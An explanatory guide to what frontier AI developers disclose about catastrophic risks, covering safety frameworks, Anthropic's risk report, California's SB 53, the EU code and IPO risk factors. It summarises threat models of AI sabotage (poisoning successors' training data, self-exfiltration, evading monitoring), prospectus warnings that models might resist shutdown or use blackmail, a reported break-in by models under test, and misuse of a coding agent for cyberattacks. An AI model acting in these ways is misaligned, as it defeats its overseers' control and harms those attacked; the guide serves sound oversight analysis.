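# What frontier AI developers publish about the harms they expect, and how to assess it

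## The documents in which AI developers describe possible harms

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 they have published documents about the severe harms their models might cause, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems with little human direction. A developer typically describes which harms it watches for, how close its models are to making them possible, and what protections it has in place. Publication was voluntary at first, but laws in the European Union and California now require some of it. Because the companies are writing about their own products, readers need to know what each document is for and what it leaves out.

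### An entry from Anthropic's first risk report

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its *Risk Report*, the first in a planned series of assessments of everything it builds. The report has entries on four catastrophic risks, and the longest entry is about sabotage by an AI model.

The entry first describes a threat in which an AI company or a government relies on a model to write much of its critical code. The model could use that access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research, and so make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic allows for several causes. The model might pursue dangerous goals persistently, pursue them only in some situations, or make an innocent mistake where the stakes are high. The company prioritises versions of the threat that could raise the likelihood of a global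 catastrophe by half or more. A threat model is a general account, like this one, of how an AI model could contribute to a kind of harm.

Anthropic then describes Claude Opus 4.6, at that time its most capable model and the one its staff used most. It reports heavy internal use for coding and data generation. It says it believes the model has no consistent dangerous goals and is not good enough at deception to make the test results worthless. It also lists its safeguards, which are monitoring of internal use, security controls, and audits that look for dangerous goals. Anthropic rates the risk "Very low but not negligible", and the summary gives no probability for that rating. Because the rating takes the safeguards into account, it is a judgement of residual risk, the risk that remains once protections are in place.

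A risk scenario is a concrete case of a threat model, with an actor, a sequence of steps and an outcome. Anthropic makes the sabotage threat more concrete by splitting it into eight pathways. In one, a model poisons the training data of its successors; in another, it copies itself out of the company's control and keeps operating; in a third, it distorts decisions inside a major government.

Sabotage is unusual in that the model itself does the harm. In Anthropic's entries on chemical and biological weapons, a person does the harm with the model's help, so the relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much the model improves someone's chance of causing harm compared with doing without it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), under which the company issues its risk reports, sets a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a developer requires stronger safeguards. A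 model crosses this threshold when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For Opus 4.6, the stronger safeguards include software that screens conversations in real time, vetting of users who receive exemptions, and controls against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

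Anthropic rates the risks from sabotage and from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from automated research "very low". Novel weapons, which might do far more damage than COVID-19, get the highest of the four ratings, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", although Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give well-resourced groups uplift in making them. The only safeguard in the summary for novel weapons is continued monitoring of what the models can do.

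Anthropic also distinguishes between marginal and absolute risk. Marginal risk is what its own models add to existing dangers, including those from other developers' models. Absolute risk is the danger the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. A company could truthfully report a small marginal risk even if the industry's total risk was large.

### The kinds of document

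The risk report is one of five kinds of document in which developers discuss severe harms. The table shows who writes each kind, when, and what it contains.

| Document | Who writes it, and when | What a reader can learn | What a reader will not find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer, as a standing policy with occasional revisions | Which severe risks the company tracks, what triggers action, and what it will then do | Whether a particular model has reached a threshold |
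| System card (or model card) | The developer, with the release of a model | Test results and safeguards for that model | The combined risk from all the company's models |
| Risk report | Anthropic, every three to six months | The company's overall judgement of risk, with safeguards counted in and unreleased models included | Redacted passages, and risks outside the company's priority list |
| Compliance framework | The developer, to meet a law | How the company applies the legal definitions and procedures | Practices that go beyond the law, and results for particular models |
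| Confidential filing | The developer, for a regulator | At most a public summary | The filing itself |

A safety framework consists mostly of conditional promises. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes an "if-then" structure that typically rests on two tests. The developer asks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm and, if it does, whether safeguards reduce the risk enough to release the model or continue training it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this structure to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development.

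The contents of these frameworks vary by company. METR, a research organisation that evaluates the dangerous abilities of AI models and proposed such policies in 2023, compared the twelve it knew of at the end of 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve include safeguards for deployed models and some arrangement for accountability, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven include a commitment to test models in a way that draws out their full abilities. This commitment is important because a threshold offers little protection if weak testing fails to show that a model has reached it.

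A framework alone doesn't show which thresholds a given model has met. Readers need a system card or a separate announcement for that. For example, OpenAI's post *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reported that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

System cards and risk reports overlap, but Anthropic says it uses them differently. In the system card, it assesses what a new model can do, especially abilities that could be used for both good and harm. In the risk report, it also considers the protections around the model, covers all its models, including those it runs only internally, and gives each threat an overall rating. The risk report still has gaps, since Anthropic withheld one appendix entirely and none of the four threat entries covers outsiders who use Claude for cyberattacks.

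Anthropic also aims to submit its risk reports to external review, in which people outside the company assess its claims. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, welcomed the new format but noted in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the reports "still largely rely on self-reporting". It also hoped that other companies would adopt the practice.

Compliance frameworks are newer. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to address both California's law on frontier AI and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. It covers two risks that the Preparedness Framework does not track as separate categories: harmful manipulation, such as election interference, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. OpenAI acknowledges that its approach to manipulation is still exploratory. When it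 introduced the document, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including the practices that go beyond what the law requires, so readers need both documents to understand the company's whole position.

The same words can also have different meanings in the two sorts of framework, so two companies can both call a catastrophe unlikely while describing events of very different size. OpenAI's compliance framework defines a severe risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its own policy for existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves the statutory definitions to separate compliance frameworks. An accident that killed a hundred people would meet OpenAI's definition but fall far short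 of Anthropic's.

There is little public evidence of developers' confidential filings, and the law determines who receives them and when. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the "publicly available summary" of a Safety and Security Framework that it maintains under the EU code, which implies that a fuller, unpublished version exists. The company has also committed to reporting certain safety incidents to the authorities within legal deadlines.

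Titles don't reliably show a document's type. Microsoft and OpenAI each have a document called the Frontier Governance Framework, but Microsoft's is its safety framework and OpenAI's is a compliance framework. NVIDIA's "Frontier AI Risk Assessment" is a standing policy, though its title sounds like a report of findings.

### How the practice spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed on 18 December with a "beta" version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), which covered four risks: cybersecurity, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats, persuasion, and model autonomy. OpenAI promised a regularly updated scorecard rating each risk before and after safeguards. It would deploy only models rated "medium" or lower after safeguards. OpenAI called its risk levels speculative and expected to refine them.

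In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. By that count, at least eight of the twenty signatories had not, including six of the original sixteen: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Some may have published since. The count also depends on what qualifies as a framework, and the Frontier Model Forum refers to "more than a dozen" companies.

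By then, publication was no longer entirely voluntary. METR's December 2025 comparison of company policies also covers the EU code and California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework. Because of the legal duties of 2025 and 2026, companies now keep compliance frameworks as well as their own policies.

The voluntary policies changed too. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, which introduced risk reports and weakened an earlier promise. The company had committed to keep the absolute risk from its models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers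 will determine how fast the field moves. GovAI preferred an honest statement of limits to promises that a company would not keep, but feared that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Framework versions as of December 2026

A quotation from a framework should be cited with its version, because the definition of a risk level can change while its name stays the same. In 2023 OpenAI defined the Critical level for cybersecurity partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. When OpenAI placed Astra at that level in 2026, it described a model that could do this across many well-protected systems, which is a lower bar.

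The table gives the latest version established for each of the eight main developers.

| Developer | Safety framework | Latest version established |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Version 2, 15 April 2025; revision announced August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.0, as listed in December 2025 |
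| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | As listed in December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | As listed in December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | As listed in December 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | As listed in December 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | As listed in December 2025 |

The last six rows come from METR's list and are the least reliable, because any of those companies may have revised its framework during 2026. The list includes version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, for example, but Anthropic issued five newer versions between February and July. Readers should check for a later edition before relying on any of the six.

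In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. A few weeks later, OpenAI found that Astra might be approaching the Critical level. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company called for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and promised to develop the framework further. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI introduced new safeguards immediately, including stricter isolation of test environments and wider monitoring, but did not release a new framework with them.

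Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the existing framework to classify Astra. On 18 November it described its safeguards further in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers measures from isolated test environments during research to protection against misuse after release. OpenAI appears not to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework by December. The April 2025 version is therefore still the one to check OpenAI's ratings against, even though the company has said it needs something broader.

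## What the law requires developers to disclose, and to whom

California law, the EU's AI Act and US securities law require AI developers to disclose risks to different audiences. In California, developers must post some documents on their websites and send others to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Under the AI Act, they disclose mainly to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. When a developer sells shares to the public, US securities law requires it to disclose risks to people deciding whether to buy them.

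Anthropic voluntarily published a sabotage assessment in February 2026. The table shows where the information in it would go if a developer disclosed only what each law requires.

| Law | What the public sees | What only the regulator sees | What the developer may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | The safety framework, and a summary of the assessment when a model is released | Summaries of the risk from internal use; incident reports | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
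| The EU's AI Act, for companies that follow its Code of Practice | Summaries, where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk | The full framework and Model Report, with test results and forecasts | From the public version, commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards; from the regulator's copy of the Model Report, only what national security law protects |
| US securities law | The risk factors in a prospectus | Draft filings, until the company files publicly | Risks that are not material to investors |

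### California's Senate Bill 53

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", defined as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws, reproduces the statute.

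The law deals with "catastrophic risk", which it defines by the size of the harm and by what the model does. There must be a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following in that incident:

- give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
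- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Sabotage could meet the last of these conditions, but only if it threatened harm on the required scale. A model that quietly distorted a company's safety research would be harder to fit into the definition, because the damage might come years later and through several other events. The definition also seems to exclude cyberattacks that a criminal directs using the model as a tool, however much damage they do, because a human is supervising.

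The statute excludes information that is already publicly available in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". This limits one common argument about marginal risk. A developer can rely on the exclusion if a textbook contains the same information, but not if the only other source is a competitor's chatbot.

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its models internally, such as a model getting around the company's oversight. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

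SB 53 largely leaves the content of the framework to the company. It does not set a threshold, prescribe a test, fix an acceptable level of risk or require a risk scenario. Its main effect is to make the company's own promises enforceable, since a large developer that fails to comply with its published framework breaks the law. This gives companies a reason to write vague promises when the public would benefit from precise ones.

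The other public document is a transparency report, which a developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in a system card. Anthropic would therefore have to summarise any sabotage assessment it made under its framework for a new model. But the statute sets no minimum level of detail for the summary and does not explicitly require individual test scores or the reasoning behind a rating.

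Much of the sabotage risk arises from a company's internal use of its model, and SB 53 has developers report on this risk confidentially. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the Office in writing. The Office must limit access to staff with "a specific need to know", and the law exempts the summaries from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request state documents. The law gives the public no right to see an assessment of a model while the company uses it only internally.

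Developers may also redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the purpose of the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. These rules cover documents that developers publish to comply with the Act's disclosure section, so they may not cover a voluntary publication such as Anthropic's risk report, which has a withheld appendix.

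Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
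- theft of, or tampering with, model weights that causes death or injury;
- deception by a model to undermine its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

This definition leaves out some serious events. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, for example, caused no known death or injury and no known damage near $1 billion. On a plain reading, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if it met the deception test. The public can't check state records to see whether OpenAI reported it, because incident reports are also exempt from the Public Records Act.

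Some information may reach the authorities through employees. SB 53 prohibits a developer from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies to reports made to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

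Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million each. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, although smaller ones have some of the same duties. The Act prohibits a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk but protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that turns out to be wrong about a risk has not necessarily broken the law.

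The fine is small for the largest companies. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the AI commentator thezvi, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $1 million every eight minutes. A lawsuit by the state might damage a company's reputation more than the fine would damage its finances.

Each year from 1 January 2027, the Office must give the Legislature and the Governor anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees. Because the information will be anonymised, it may show how often developers report incidents without revealing which company had them.

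### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU regulates models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks that come from the most advanced capabilities. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 of the Act requires companies to evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

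The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties. Its safety chapter, published by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in July 2025, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. CSET reports that companies following the code receive a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they are complying with the Act. The code itself, however, states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

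The European Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The Act still applies to Meta, which has to show in some other way that it meets its duties.

#### Risks and scenarios

Signatories must consider four specified risks: CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. Sabotage fits best under loss of control. Unlike SB 53, the chapter sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage for that risk.

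The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to develop "appropriate" risk scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. This duty takes up one sentence, which sets no standard for the number of scenarios or their level of detail except that these also be appropriate. The glossary defines a scenario as one in which a systemic risk "might materialise", and doesn't require an actor, a sequence of steps or a probability. Companies could therefore claim to have complied whether they wrote one page or a hundred. The AI Office could still object to a very thin scenario, because the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk.

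#### What the AI Office receives

A signatory explains its conclusions in a Model Report, which it gives to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later.

The sabotage assessment would need far more detail here than in a Californian summary. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the code, shows that the company must:

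- justify why the risk is acceptable, explain its safety margins, and identify conditions under which the justification would fail;
- describe the results of its risk modelling, which traces the ways a model could lead to harm, and give its estimates of the risk;
- compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities;
- provide all relevant test results, explain how it obtained them, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
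- include available reports from outside evaluators, and describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The random samples let officials read what the model did instead of relying on the company's score. Officials can also check later whether any of the stated conditions for failure have been met. For example, a company might judge sabotage unlikely because its monitoring catches suspicious actions. If the model then learned to avoid the monitoring, the company would have to update its report.

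The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires redactions. A company must revise the report if a serious incident, a near miss or a change in the model materially undermines the report's reasoning. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The reporting duty begins when a model goes on the market, so a model used only internally does not appear to need its own Model Report.

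Companies also send the AI Office their unredacted safety framework, within five business days of giving it final approval. The framework must contain forecasts. Companies divide risks into tiers, and for each risk they must estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. These forecasts could give officials time to prepare for a dangerous capability, and would let them compare a company's past expectations with what happened.

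#### What the public receives

Signatories have to disclose much less to the public. They must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A published Model Report summary has to include a high-level description of the results and the safeguards. Signatories can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make the safeguards less effective. They don't need to publish a summary if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model already judged safe.

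The publication rule doesn't mention scenarios or forecasts, so a company can leave both out of its published summary. If a summary contains no scenario for loss of control, the company may still have written a detailed one and sent it to the AI Office.

#### Incidents and enforcement

The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days to report that its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must also submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

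The Hugging Face break-in appears to fit the cybersecurity category, even without any injuries. It could therefore require a report in Europe within five days, though SB 53 might not cover it. That report would not automatically be public either, because the EU AI Act's confidentiality rules apply to what companies send to the AI Office.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission can request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, and companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. The Act permits fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* figure of $4.6 billion for Anthropic's 2025 revenue, so a fine in 2026 could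 reach about $138 million.

The Commission may request information from a company without the public hearing about it, so published fines and recalls will not show everything the Commission is doing.

The AI Office may also lack the staff to make full use of what it receives. When the chairs of the safety chapter published the code, they recommended expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They expected only 5 to 15 companies to fall under the systemic-risk rules, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. They also observed that nobody at the Office was assigned to follow frontier developments and work out what they meant for its work.

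### New York and China

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, a shorter deadline than SB 53's. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

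According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, China's rules impose no duties based on a model's capability. A Chinese developer could therefore build a model as capable as Claude or GPT, and Chinese law would not require it to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk. It might still have such duties abroad, since the EU's rules apply to foreign companies that put their models on the European market.

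### Risk factors in a prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The statement includes a prospectus with a section on "risk factors". Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the statement misstates a material fact or misleads by omitting one. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that this changes the status of Anthropic's warnings, because risk factors are statements "made under liability", whereas the company's earlier talk of existential risk also helped its brand.

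Securities law focuses on financial loss. A risk factor typically explains how an event could harm the company's business, even if the event would be far worse for everyone else. SB 53 takes nearly the opposite approach, since it does not count a fall in share value as property damage.

Companies can first submit a draft for confidential SEC review. Anthropic did so on 1 June 2026. OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had "recently submitted" its own draft (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* dates that draft to 22 May. A company must make its filing public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Anthropic's became public on 26 October. OpenAI's remains confidential, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would not go public before 2027.

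Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors. SpaceX's devoted 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that models might "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to stay in operation. Anthropic also warns that it could face lawsuits over harm caused by its models.

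These warnings don't necessarily contradict the low rating that Anthropic gave sabotage in February, although they sound more alarming. The risk report assesses how likely a harm is, while a prospectus lists things that could go wrong, and the passages quoted in the press give no probabilities. Anthropic could believe that a model is unlikely to resist shutdown and still think investors should know it might.

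The descriptions of safeguards are easier to compare. The sabotage rating assumed working safeguards. In the S-1, Anthropic tells investors that its safeguards against misuse might be circumvented, become outdated or be disabled by accident, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported. It also says it cannot guarantee that it will correctly identify capabilities it should restrict. A low rating depends on assuming that these failures won't happen, though Anthropic's admissions don't show that the February rating was wrong. A careful reader of the risk report would want to know how Anthropic tests its safeguards for each of them.

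The difference is larger on automated research. Anthropic rated that risk "very low" in February. In October it warned that AI development could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", and that models might pass on flaws "difficult to detect or remediate" to their successors. The change could reflect eight months of technical progress, the cautious style of a prospectus, or both. The S-1 gives no probability, so readers can't tell how far Anthropic's own estimate has moved.

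The S-1 also covers cyberattacks by outsiders using Claude, which the risk report's threat entries omit. According to NDTV Profit, the filing describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to try to infiltrate about 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic also tells investors that its identity checks vary with how customers access its models, which could make it harder to keep malicious users out.

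Opinions differ on how much the filing reveals. Jay Ritter, a specialist in public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks. Leaving out a material risk can lead to a lawsuit, while including a remote one rarely does. Thezvi thinks Anthropic nevertheless played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating the control of AI systems as an ordinary technical problem. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund increasingly autonomous AI while admitting that the AI's abilities could outpace safety.

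The number of pages is therefore a poor guide to how worried a company is. A prospectus is more useful for finding gaps in the safety documents. If a company warns investors about a danger that its risk reports and system cards don't assess, as Anthropic did with misuse for cyberattacks, it should be able to explain the omission. Readers can't make the same check on OpenAI until its filing is public.

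## How companies choose which risks to write about

Anthropic warned investors about cyberattacks by outsiders using Claude, but did not include these attacks in the four threat entries in its February 2026 risk report. Every developer makes similar choices. Its models might cause many harms, from bad medical advice to a pandemic, and it picks a few to cover with threat models, thresholds and regular testing. It leaves the others to usage policies or research teams, or does nothing about them.

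The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, describes safety frameworks in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* as a way to manage "large-scale risks to public safety and national security", which limits the risks they cover. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published criteria for choosing among the risks within that scope.

### The stated criteria

OpenAI begins with a "holistic risk assessment" that combines its own research with advice from academics, industry bodies and the US government. It can then place a capability in a "Tracked Category", which it measures before each major release and prepares safeguards for, or a "Research Category", which it studies further without setting a High or Critical threshold.

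To enter the tracked group, a capability must create a risk that meets all five criteria in OpenAI's April 2025 framework:

- plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm;
- measurable: it can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm;
- severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage;
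- net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of actor using the tools of about 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or nothing feasible can stop it once it has begun.

OpenAI judges whether a risk is new by comparing it with a 2021 baseline, so it cannot dismiss a risk on the grounds that today's chatbots already create it. A harm can also count as new if only governments could cause it before and amateurs now can. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly informed these criteria.

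Anthropic set out its criteria in an appendix to the February report, and it seems to weigh them together instead of requiring a threat to meet each one. It looks for threats that combine high likelihood with large potential damage, and where AI clearly adds to the danger from other technologies. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that. It also considers whether work on one threat would help it prepare for others, and whether people would get much warning.

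For the first criterion, Anthropic sometimes reasons informally and sometimes estimates expected damage, multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results. Considering expected damage helps explain why sabotage is on the list, even though a model that tampers with safety research doesn't directly hurt anyone. Anthropic reasons that if sabotage made a global catastrophe 50 per cent more likely, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half that from the catastrophe itself.

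OpenAI won't track a risk it can't measure, whereas Anthropic gives extra weight to threats with few early warning signs. Anthropic kept novel chemical and biological weapons on its list while calling that threat model "inherently uncertain". Being hard to detect in advance could therefore lower a danger's priority at OpenAI and raise it at Anthropic.

Anthropic also defends its short list by arguing that concentrating on a few risks produces stronger safeguards and better analysis, some of which will apply to other risks. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the list short, but it doesn't help a reader judge whether Anthropic chose the right four threats.

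### Severity floors

Most of these criteria leave a lot of room for judgement, but the severity floor, the smallest harm a document counts, leaves less. The table applies three floors to two hypothetical events.

| Source of the floor | Smallest harm that counts | A cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage | AI-run manipulation that swings a national election |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Too small by a factor of about 100 | Excluded, unless deaths or economic damage on that scale followed |
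| California's SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Large enough if the damage is to property, but only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight | Excluded, because it causes neither kind of harm |
| Anthropic's risk report | Harms such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" | Too small, unless it set off something much worse | Possibly included, if the country was powerful and the consequences were extreme |

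OpenAI applies its floor to the worst plausible case in each area of capability. It tracks cybersecurity because some attacks could cause far more than $2 billion in damage, and its tests and safeguards for those attacks should also help against smaller ones. Election manipulation doesn't get this indirect protection, because OpenAI doesn't track any larger risk of the same type.

Anthropic's expected-damage calculation could rank the cyberattack above a larger catastrophe. Suppose a $2 billion attack is certain to happen, and a $1 trillion catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The expected damage is $2 billion for the attack and $1 billion for the catastrophe, so the attack should come first. It would still fall outside Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk, because the damage is below the definition's minimum, whatever its probability.

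What a floor measures can matter more than how high it is. If OpenAI lowered its floor to California's $1 billion, the cyberattack would qualify but the stolen election still would not, because a stolen election may kill no one and destroy no property. The EU's Code of Practice avoids this problem by requiring companies to consider harmful manipulation without setting a minimum number of deaths or dollars.

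### OpenAI and persuasion

OpenAI has put persuasion on its list of risks, removed it, and partly restored it under another name. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) first listed it as one of four tracked risks. The company reasoned that strong persuasion, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, had been rare because it took so much human effort, but that a model could produce any persuasive content within its ability at almost no cost.

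OpenAI set four levels for how persuasive a model could be. A "low" model was about as persuasive as a poor article, and a "medium" model matched typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. A "high" model would match a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A "critical" model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. A "high" rating after safeguards would have blocked a model's release.

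In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It said that persuasion risks did not fit the framework's specific definition of severe harm. It also argued that many of the problems needed solutions at a "systemic or societal level", and pointed to its support for industry standards and state laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced the change, lists the measures OpenAI would rely on instead: its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

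OpenAI's appeal to severity is hard to follow because its threshold for severity had barely changed. In 2023 it defined catastrophic risk as "hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage" or severe harm to "many individuals". The 2025 version kept the economic figure and changed "many" to "thousands". Persuasion had met the earlier definition, and OpenAI did not explain why persuasion no longer qualified or which of the five criteria it failed.

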